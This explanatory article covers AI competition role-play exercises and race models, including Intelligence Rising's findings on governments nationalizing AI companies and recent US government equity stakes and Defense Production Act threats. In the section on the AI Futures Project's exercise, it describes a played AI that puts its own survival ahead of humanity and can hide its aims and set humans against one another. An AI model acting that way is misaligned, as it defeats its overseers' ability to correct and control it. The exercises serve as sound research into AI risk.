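# Unanticipated Strategies That Players Invent in AI Competition Exercises

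## Race models, role-play exercises and the moves that separate them

AI competition exercises are facilitated role-plays about rivalry over advanced artificial intelligence. Players act as governments and AI companies, and in some versions as the press or the AI system itself. Over an afternoon, they play through months or years in which each side wants to be the first to have the most capable AI. A facilitator describes the state of the world, hears what the players want to do and decides what happens. The form descends from wargames that the Prussian military developed in the late eighteenth century, but its use for AI is recent. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried out what became Intelligence Rising, probably the best documented of these exercises, in July 2017. Others include an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, and RAND's Tsunami, which is about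 coalitions of middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not leading developers of AI).

The players take free-form actions, describing in their own words what they want to attempt instead of picking from a list. They have used this freedom to nationalize companies, start joint projects, recruit smaller states, leak secrets, trade favours and attack whoever was ahead. In race models, the simplest mathematical accounts of the same competition, rivals developing AI choose only how much safety to give up for speed.

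### The two-state race

Game theorists describe a game by its players, the actions open to each player, the information each has when choosing, and the payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each possible outcome. The menu of a model or exercise is the list of actions it offers. The strategy space is larger because it includes every strategy open to the parties, including those nobody has thought to write down.

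The smallest useful race model has two states, A and B. Each can either race, putting speed ahead of caution, or restrain itself. They choose once, at the same time. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and only their order matters. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states hold back, AI arrives later and more safely, and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets the technology first and receives 4, while its rival receives 1. If both race, neither gains a lead, both face the extra danger, and each receives 2.

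If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant action. The payoffs are symmetrical, so racing is also dominant for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The outcome in which both race is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either state can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because B's best reply is still to race even if it believes A's promise. Neither state can change the payoffs, whereas much of what people attempt in exercises is meant to change them or bring someone else into the game.

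### Racing to the Precipice

The table is coarse, with only two states and two options, and it takes the danger of racing as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams, lets each choose from a continuous range of safety levels, and derives the chance of disaster from those choices.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5 and loses to a team with capability 1.0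 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7. Everyone then faces a 70% chance of disaster.

The payoffs depend on a quantity that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Another quantity, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, so when µ is large, the most skilled team will usually win however many precautions the others skip.

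The derivation is short in the case where no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. (That sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources and did not know how hard the problem was.) All teams are then in the same position, choose the same s, and win with probability 1/n. Let one team shave its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. Against that, in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now carries an extra risk ε, an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

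s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), and zero once µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity raise it; a greater role for skill lowers it. As µ approaches zero the teams abandon precautions altogether.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases. If each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weak teams gamble most. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins and looks only at its lead Δ over the runner-up. It sets its safety at Δ/e, the level at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to compete. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

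| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, as most people would guess. Less obviously, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has to gamble to win, and a leader that sees a close rival can't take full precautions without risking its lead.

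Both patterns have exceptions, which matter to anyone using the model for advice. Making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when enmity and µ are both low. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk. With private knowledge, e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and about 0.5% for five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is seldom weak. Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ = 2, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

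The model shows what follows if rivals differ only in capability and control only their own precautions. It isn't evidence about actual laboratories or states, but it helps identify which quantities matter. Armstrong and colleagues go beyond these assumptions when they suggest remedies, which include building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging groups into joint projects and perhaps keeping private knowledge secret. In the model, these remedies would change e, n or what the teams know. Each team chooses only its own level of precaution, so someone outside the game would have to carry them out.

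*Racing to the Precipice* models two or more rivals trading safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues listed refinements they had left out: fuzzy information about capability, levels of enmity that differ between teams, uncertainty about safety, and a race that unfolds over time. Later race models are richer, so game theory may still be able to represent a move that is missing from this model.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

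In a role-play exercise, the players decide whether to merge, spy or bargain. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) bases its case for the method partly on older literature, which recommends role-play where outcomes depend on several parties' interacting decisions and where those parties' options are "ambiguous or poorly known". A modeller has to list the possible moves in advance, so if nobody knows what they are, it may be better to put people into the situation and see what they try. Avin and colleagues also expected conflict between players to make them more inventive, which seems plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

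For its first two years, the exercise run by Avin and colleagues had hardly any rules. At more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, players chose their own roles and did whatever time and imagination allowed. They broke up technology companies, lured researchers from one country to another, bought or stole information, and interfered with the supply of specialised hardware. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic without being too conservative and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that about one action in ten be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. That instruction is sensible for exploring, but it also means that some unlikely moves appear because the designers asked for them.

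The structured version came out of a 2019 design workshop. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules and what happened in four years of play. Two teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play companies, typically an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one, Tencent or Baidu. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three.

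Each turn begins with negotiation, in which teams can talk to anyone they like, publicly or privately. Each team then chooses two free-form "policy actions", such as a law, a treaty offer, a burglary or a recruitment drive. The limit of two makes attention scarce, so a government that uses one action on its re-election has only one left for everything else.

Besides taking its two actions, each team allocates its research capacity. Unlike the actions, the research options come from a menu, a technology tree in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It can be either an AI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection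 of AI services.

Teams may keep their actions or their research secret, but at least one of the two actions must be public, according to an undated briefing for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. All teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once, handling the secret part in private. A turn resembles the two-state race in that teams choose simultaneously with partial information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, teams cannot change whether they know one another's capabilities, whereas a team in Intelligence Rising can hide a project, announce one it does not have, or try to break into another team's.

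Every team has scores for hard power (roughly, military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and the facilitator uses these to judge actions. The briefing describes rolls of several six-sided dice, with a 5 or a 6 counting as a success, so each die succeeds a third of the time. If one success is enough, three dice give about a 70% chance. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of "talent" assigned to it, so a team could improve a project's odds by concentrating its researchers on it.

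A session has four to six turns of about half an hour each. In the preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), a US election every second turn marks four years, so a turn represents about two years and a whole game roughly a decade. A shared score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and commonly falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody has dealt with the harm from new AI systems or because the United States and China have been attacking each other.

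The rules on winning serve as the game's payoffs. According to the briefing, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, or if one of its four scores stays 3 above the next highest for a full turn. Everybody loses if stability reaches zero or if somebody builds the transformative technology without adequate safety. These conditions can influence how teams play. A government that builds up cyber power may be showing how governments think about AI, or it may be pursuing one of the printed ways to win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues link the win conditions to states' accumulation of power and describe the game as implicitly zero-sum.

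### Adjudication

One sample action in the preprint has Tencent recruiting AI researchers through its popular video games. The rules cover research capacity, but they don't mention video games or specify how many engineers a good one would attract. Somebody has to adjudicate, which means deciding whether the campaign works and what follows from it.

Wargamers have several ways to judge players' actions. In the simplest, the facilitator rules directly. Matrix games use a structured table to weigh the resources behind an action. Some exercises appoint a separate group, the white cell, only to judge, which helps when players might doubt the facilitator's impartiality. Intelligence Rising relies on the facilitator's judgement, supported by the teams' scores and dice.

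Dice can make the facilitator's rulings look more mechanical than they are. Before a roll, the facilitator decides which score is relevant, whether another team or a domestic institution stands in the way, and how difficult the action should be. After the roll, the facilitator decides what a success achieves. A successful recruitment drive might bring in one unit of talent or three, and might or might not annoy the company that lost the recruits.

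Avin and colleagues acknowledged that the results of the early, unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to keep that model sound by following research on AI and AI strategy, and they ended each session with a debriefing where players could say what had surprised them and dispute how the facilitator had resolved their actions. The structured rules left facilitators with less discretion, but still some. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled the nationalization of a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. The facilitators passed lessons on to one another, which presumably made their rulings more alike. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this also made the facilitators' impressions less independent.

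A race model uses a formula instead of a facilitator to determine the outcome. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest value of c − s wins, and any reader can check the result or change an assumption and recalculate. Readers can't do this with a ruling that a facilitator makes in thirty seconds. However, a facilitator can rule on a proposal that no one foresaw and that a formula doesn't cover.

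When a report on an exercise describes a clever move, the player's choice of the move and the move's success are evidence of different things. A player thought of the move and considered it worth one of only two actions, which shows that the strategy space contains at least that much. Whether the move succeeded depended largely on what the facilitator believed. If a company fights off its government in a game, the result shows that a well-informed researcher found such resistance credible. That is useful to know, but it is much weaker than evidence that a real company would prevail.

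### What lies behind the 43 games

Almost everything known about play in Intelligence Rising comes from the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, close to 200 hours of play. The three facilitators were Shahar Avin (20 games), James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15), with some games shared. All three helped create the exercise and are among the study's four authors.

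The three facilitators worked from memory, with some written records to help. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the main events and how strongly each of eleven themes had featured. Forms exist for 17 games (40%), and about a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator a summary of his own forms. Each then independently wrote down which storylines, strategies and behaviour had recurred, and they sorted their notes into clusters in a joint session. Twelve of the clusters covered recurring features of play.

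This procedure yields an agreed impression rather than counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened in "quite a few games" or in "a large minority", and the reader cannot turn such phrases into rates. Many of the games had no form to correct the facilitator's memory, and the oldest had been played nearly four years earlier. Facilitators probably remembered dramatic moves better than quiet ones, which would bias the account towards the dramatic ones.

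The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who had expert knowledge of AI or its governance, or were training for such work, and in at least 10 games more than half of the players were professionals in the field. Their expertise makes the games somewhat more realistic, but recruitment was by word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread. Of the games held in a physical location, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States and the rest elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore. None of these was in China, although every game included the Chinese government as a role, so China's behaviour in the games shows how these players imagined China would act.

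The study excludes every game that used the "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023 based on the growing research into how governments might regulate frontier AI. This happens to help in studying invented moves, because players in the remaining games had to come up with their own policies. The facilitators also noticed that people were more creative in person, because teammates argued with one another in a way that video calls did not encourage. The study pools online and in-person games, so the size of that effect is unknown.

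The study is therefore better evidence of what people try than of how often they try it, and it is weakest as evidence of whether those attempts would work outside the exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede much of this and add that designers who also facilitate will push the story in particular directions, knowingly or not.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The second exercise begins much closer to the crisis. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI systems surpass human experts by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The group's exercise lets others play through the same period and reach their own endings.

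In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session he took part in. A dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US President, another played the President's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire field of AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at building its successors. A facilitator from the project guided the game.

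The seats vary between sessions. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Because the company's leadership and safety team have separate seats, their players can come into conflict. Neither the two-state race nor Intelligence Rising's four teams separate these roles. In the Montréal version, the facilitator is called "Reality", plays everyone who has no seat, and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain. Turns cover one to three months, and a session takes three to four hours.

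The AI player starts by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. Both the project and Adler believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend, so the exercise leaves those values to chance. Adler got a bad roll. His character was not malicious, but it was to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. He points out that his plans were probably worse than those a superintelligence would devise, a limitation any human player would share.

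Making the AI a player changes the structure of the game. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the AI is a prize, and the danger is a probability calculated after the race ends. Here the danger comes from an AI player that can bargain, hide its aims and set the humans against one another.

The starting date also has a large effect on play. Parzival's announcement of a Munich session, *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, reproduced the project's explanation. Play opens in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because it was the last one they felt able to predict with any confidence, and because after it "major governments will consider extreme moves". Most sessions end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion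 of Taiwan, and occasionally a world war. The Montréal session opened instead in January 2028, with an AI that could do the work of a remote employee.

A game that opens on the eve of the crisis will produce many drastic moves and few patient ones. Players can't spend ten years building trust in a session that covers about a year, whereas a game of Intelligence Rising leaves room for that. If players in the AI Futures exercise resort to emergency powers, the opening scene is part of the reason. The public record of the AI Futures exercise is also different. It consists largely of participants' recollections, event announcements and the designers' brief summary, so it can show that somebody made a move but provides very little evidence of how common the move is.

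### Three senses of "unanticipated"

People who attend these exercises often report that the players did something nobody had anticipated. Calling a move unanticipated can mean at least three different things, and each requires different evidence.

A move may be **absent from the race model**. This is easy to check because a race model lists every move available to the players. In the two-state table, they can race or show restraint, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, they choose a level of safety. Neither model lets a player hack a rival, merge with one, or pay one to slow down. By this standard, almost everything that happens in an exercise is unanticipated, even hiring an engineer, so making an unanticipated move takes little ingenuity. The move can still matter a great deal for the model if including it would change what the rivals ought to do.

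A move may be **absent from the options the exercise itself offers**. This is harder to establish, because a free-form exercise has no complete list of permitted actions, and its rules, scores and suggestions cover many possible moves. The briefing for Intelligence Rising tells players that they can take military action, shape public narratives, develop legislation, hack other teams, hire talent, negotiate and collaborate. A team that breaks into a competitor's servers is therefore doing something that the race models leave out but the briefing suggests. A move should count as new in this sense only if the rules had no ready way to deal with it.

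At least one case comes close. According to the preprint, computing resources became so contentious in most games that the designers, at a participant's request, built a new mechanism to represent them. The existing scores had been too crude for what players were fighting over. The case also shows why the date of a game matters. Once the designers have written a rule for a move, later players no longer have to invent it.

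Finally, a move may have been **surprising to the facilitators**. This is the most interesting of the three claims, because the facilitators had designed the game, knew the literature and had seen dozens of sessions, but it also has the least evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that international relations experts would expect many of the recurring trends but not others, and they never say which trends belong in which group. The one pattern they call "surprisingly common" is a late-game situation in which one bloc leads in cyber power and the other in AI research. They were surprised by how often this familiar kind of imbalance came up. They also describe how their views changed over four years of facilitating, mostly about the danger of races, the terms that an agreement would need and the pace of AI progress, but none of them reports changing their mind because a player made a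 move they had never imagined.

The facilitators' report forms also suggest that the organisers expected such moves. The forms covered eleven themes, including agreements between states or companies, military action and threats, espionage and cyber operations, and competition for research talent. The facilitators even complained of too little invention in regulation, where players in government teams often struggled to think of effective measures.

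Most of the documented moves are therefore unanticipated only in the sense that the race models leave them out. For example, neither the two-state table nor *Racing to the Precipice* can represent a government taking control of an AI company. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising often saw governments attempt this, and could judge it with the scores and dice they already had.

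## Nationalizing AI companies or taking them into partnership

In Intelligence Rising, a government usually takes over a company after they have already worked together for several turns. The rules create four separate teams and don't require a government to side with the company from its own country, but players tend to do so anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players of the Chinese government and of Tencent or Baidu spending most turns around the same table and planning their actions together without being told to cooperate. The American government's players have to work harder, spending the early turns persuading American companies to join forces and often offering something in return, such as favourable regulation.

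By the middle of the game, these alliances tend to produce joint organisations. American companies may set up a shared body for AI safety. A government and a company may also form a public-private partnership, sharing the funding or control of AI development without full state ownership. Governments take over companies late in the game, as radically transformative AI gets close. In the study's examples, China nationalizes Tencent, while the United States takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division or forms a partnership to build and deploy the technology.

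Governments nationalize AI companies or partner with them because the companies are better at AI research. A state can back a company and let it race on the state's behalf, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw in most games. A state that wants to compete directly with another state often has to obtain a company's research capacity first. This direct competition, which often requires nationalization, occurred in "a large minority of games".

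In a footnote, the study defines "nationalisation" to include partnerships as well as complete takeovers, so the minority probably includes games in which no state owned a company. The study also lists partnerships among the ways states race through companies, and it doesn't explain when a partnership counts as nationalisation and when it counts as racing through a company. It does support the conclusions that players regularly bring state and company together towards the end of a game, and that full state ownership is the less common form in the United States.

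### Judging a takeover

Suppose the American government team wants to nationalize Microsoft. It spends one of its two policy actions for the turn and names its target to the facilitator, who then decides who could stop it. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, an American attempt has to pass extra checks. One tests the country's internal stability and represents opposition in Congress. Another tests the government's soft power against the company's and represents a legal challenge. If the attempt succeeds, the facilitator still has to decide whether the two teams merge or a new organisation appears alongside them, and how much of the company's research the state can now direct.

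A Chinese attempt passes more easily, because the facilitators treated complete nationalization as acceptable in China and unacceptable in the West.

The study gives no odds, but a hypothetical example shows how much extra checks can matter. If each check is a roll of three dice that needs at least one 5 or 6, it succeeds about 70% of the time. A Chinese government that needs one successful roll would then take over its company in about 70% of attempts. An American government would succeed in about 50% of attempts if it needed two successful rolls, and in about 35% if it needed three because it had to overcome both Congress and the courts. Even if the players and their attempts were the same, there could therefore be twice as many Chinese takeovers as American ones.

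The facilitator's rulings probably also affect which teams try to nationalize. A team with only two actions has good reason not to use one on a plan that Congress is likely to block. It may ask for a partnership instead, in which case the American preference for partnerships would be partly a response to those rulings.

### The contrast between the United States and China

Very little of the reported difference in success is a finding, because the facilitators decided in advance that one country's attempts would be harder.

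The players' behaviour is better evidence. No rule made the Chinese teams sit together or American companies deceive their government, which the facilitators saw much more often than Chinese companies deceiving theirs. Still, the design somewhat encouraged this behaviour. Avin and colleagues built the first structured version partly to explore how far states would pay for the harm caused by their "corporate champions", and they staffed each government team with a president and a defence chief. Each country also had only one company, so a government looking for an ally at home had only one option.

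The players were mostly Western and could only act out their own idea of China. Many were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, though the facilitators add that comfort in a role may not make the portrayal accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite research finding that the Chinese state interferes more in private firms, and that research is better evidence for the contrast than the games are.

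Facilitators could distinguish the two effects with little extra work by recording attempts to nationalize separately from successes and, in some games, applying the same checks to both countries. The published study does neither. If Chinese teams still nationalized more often under the same checks, the players' beliefs would be the likely reason.

### Who controls deployment, and the Defense Production Act

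In the games, American partnerships often leave the company with the final decision on deploying radically transformative AI, while the state keeps its armed forces and can use them to protect the company until it finishes the work. These terms seem to favour the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute them to the size of the companies, whose research capacity and ready cash grow to match or exceed what the government can put into AI.

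The American government can legally override companies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. The act lets a president intervene widely in the economy, usually by ordering private firms to supply the armed forces in a war or an emergency. President Trump also used it in his first term to get ventilators from General Motors for the COVID-19 pandemic.

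Players very rarely invoke the Act. The facilitators think companies escape it because of the soft and economic power they have built up by the later stages of the game. That is plausible, but the facilitators' view is not independent evidence, because they chose to let a company's soft power count against a takeover. Governments also tend to act towards the end of the game, when companies are best able to resist. Companies are weaker earlier, but governments then have a less obvious reason to act.

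Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore recommend that governments work out the options for nationalization early, with ample safeguards and attention to the companies' concerns, so that nobody has to improvise a takeover in a crisis. They think nationalization in the United States may require the Defense Production Act or new legislation.

### Does nationalization solve the coordination problem?

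The facilitators write that nationalization "most effectively solves the coordination challenges", especially when international agreements reinforce it, and that it gives the best chance of meeting the game's win conditions. They attribute China's greater success in organizing safe development at home largely to how easily it can nationalize its companies.

A state that controls its AI company can order safety research without bargaining for it, and has less reason to worry that the company is secretly breaking its promises. Companies often cut corners on safety near the end of the games. A government owner could prevent this if it cared more about safety than the company did, and players generally portrayed both governments as more responsible than the companies.

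But the usual game has one American company and one Chinese company. Nationalizing Microsoft in such a game ends a disagreement between Microsoft and Washington, but it can't end a race between American laboratories because there is only one. The real United States has several companies competing to build the most capable AI, so a government that took over one would still have to deal with the rest. Taking over all of them would reduce the number of competitors, which usually lowers the danger in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, but that is a far larger step than most of these players took.

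Between countries, nationalization could make things worse. A government can tell itself that a foreign company's lead is a commercial matter, which is harder once a rival state owns the company. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to keep it from reaching radically transformative AI. Pooling resources can also widen the gap between the blocs. In one of the study's examples, China nationalizes Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power, and the facilitators found that large gaps in cyber or military power made a safe outcome less likely. (Since a lead in cyber power can also win the game, some players may nationalize a company for that reason alone.)

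Keeping governments out was generally no safer. When neither state did much, American companies tended to get ahead and often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. A count of how games ended with and without takeovers would be useful, but the study doesn't include one. Very few games combined nationalization with an international agreement. The players in those games were presumably more inclined to cooperate from the start, yet deception still broke some of the agreements.

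More direct evidence against the claim comes from teams' decisions to deploy. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, whether a company or a state was in charge, even though state control may have led to more safety research earlier on.

### Takeovers in other exercises

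Few takeovers are well documented outside Intelligence Rising. In the unstructured games that preceded it, players taxed technology companies or broke them up, and breaking up a company increases the number of developers. The actions that Avin and colleagues published from those games do not include nationalization, but they published only a selection.

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, the players act as the president's senior national security officials. They face a crisis, discuss courses of action that their staffs present, and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, and a companion RAND report covers four runs of another. The group could recommend taking over a company, but because every player acts as a government official, no one has the job of resisting, suing or holding out for better terms.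 In Intelligence Rising, that kind of resistance turns many American takeovers into partnerships.

The AI Futures Project's exercise has separate seats for a company's leadership and its safety team, so it could test whether the safety staff would side with the government against their employer. Intelligence Rising can't test this.

### Government stakes in technology companies

Outside the games, the US government has been rapidly buying stakes in companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the policy. Earlier administrations also bought shares, but mostly during wars or financial crises and with Congress's approval.

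The government took its largest stake, in the chipmaker Intel, in August 2025. President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Days later, by Trump's own account, he suggested to Tan that Intel give the government 10%, and Tan agreed. The government committed $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was grant money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, and the rest came from another federal programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government received shares but no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In 2026 another chipmaker, GlobalFoundries, announced an agreement that gives the government roughly 2%.

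These deals are a partial test of the facilitators' rulings. In the game, facilitators may require an American takeover to get past Congress first. The administration took its stakes without asking Congress, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News. He expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections, to investigate the stakes in 2027. Congress may still become an obstacle, but only after the purchases, so a facilitator who wanted to model this would let the action succeed and roll for the backlash two turns later.

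A 10% stake in Intel is far from nationalization, though, and the extra checks were meant for complete takeovers. The closest real attempt at control involved a battery startup, Pure Lithium. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* relays a Reuters report that the Commerce Department sought 51% of the company in July 2026. Pure Lithium offered 9.9% and refused when the department insisted on 51%. It had far less soft power than a company like Alphabet, so if the report is right, even a weak company can sometimes resist a government takeover.

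Government stakes in AI developers have so far only been discussed. In June 2026 Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. In the games, the American government approaches the companies, so an offer from a company is a small surprise. A 5% stake would give the public part of the profits but, on its own, very little say over what a company deploys.

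Trump later told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he flatly said no when asked about nationalizing the leading AI laboratories. In November 2026 he also raised the possibility of buying into Nvidia, whose chips train most advanced AI. The White House said people should take the suggestion seriously, but he announced no plan. The government owns no part of Nvidia but already has a financial interest in some of its sales. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule under which companies that want approval to sell certain AI chips to China must give the US government part of the proceeds.

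All of these cases are American. They can't show whether a real Chinese takeover would go as smoothly as the facilitators allowed.

### Compulsion without ownership

In the game, a state that takes over a company can gain its research capacity and control over its decisions in a single action. The American government has acquired shares in Intel without gaining much control over the company. Separately, it has tried to control companies without owning shares in them, repeatedly using the Defense Production Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the act as a wartime law that has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy.

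In an early use of the Defense Production Act on AI, the Biden administration made developers report the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further, threatening to invoke the Act to make Anthropic give up its limits on how its AI system Claude could be used, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical objections to unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week and also called it a "supply chain risk". The threat and the label are hard to reconcile, since the threat treats Anthropic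 as too important to be allowed to refuse and the label treats it as unsafe to rely on.

Anthropic was worth about $380 billion at the time, so its economic power did not prevent the threat. This is some evidence against the facilitators' explanation of why players so rarely invoke the Act in their games. But threatening to use a law is easier than using it. In Intelligence Rising, players can threaten a company during negotiations without using either of their actions, and a facilitator recalling how often players invoked the Act may not count the times they only mentioned it.

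In November 2026, after Jensen Huang had left his post as Nvidia's chief executive, the *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act as leverage to get him reinstated. The report relies on three anonymous people, and a Pentagon official flatly denied it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. It is not clear whether anyone conveyed a threat to Nvidia. Trump has confirmed that he called into a meeting of Nvidia's board to press for Huang's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The board reinstated Huang.

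According to one of the anonymous officials, the Act offers no clear way to install a chief executive, but the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would reduce the company's profits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the Act as effectively letting federal agencies nationalize companies or take control of their operations. On the official's account, the Act is useful less directly, because it makes refusing the government expensive. A facilitator who accepted that account would have the Act improve a government's odds in a negotiation but not give it control of the company.

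None of this settles who decides when an AI system is ready for release. In the games, American companies usually kept that decision. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In September the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). By October, Conner was describing a newer framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If Conner is right, Washington is gaining some of the power over deployment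 that American players seldom got from a partnership, and it is doing so without owning any of the developers.

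## Joint projects and agreements to slow down

Taking over a company can end a dispute between that company and its own government, but the government abroad is still racing. Players who want to cooperate with the foreign rival have three main options. They can share safety research while everyone keeps competing, get every party to agree to slow or stop work on more capable AI, or build the most advanced system in one joint project.

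Sharing safety research requires less of a team than a pause or a joint project. A team that publishes this research keeps its lead in everything else and benefits if a rival's AI becomes less likely to cause a disaster. A pause requires each team to give up progress, and it can fail if one capable team stays out or cheats. In a joint project, rivals have to show each other their most sensitive work and agree on who decides when the system is ready.

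In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues sometimes saw companies coordinate their safety projects or set up a joint research body with a government. They also saw companies that had neglected safety until the end of a game try to get governments and rivals to pay for the missing research. Sharing can also fail for less selfish reasons. A company may keep a safety result private because publishing it could reveal how to build a more capable system, and a company that receives the result may lack the time or staff to adapt it. The facilitators doubt that contributions will ever be equal, but they still think agreements to share are worth having.

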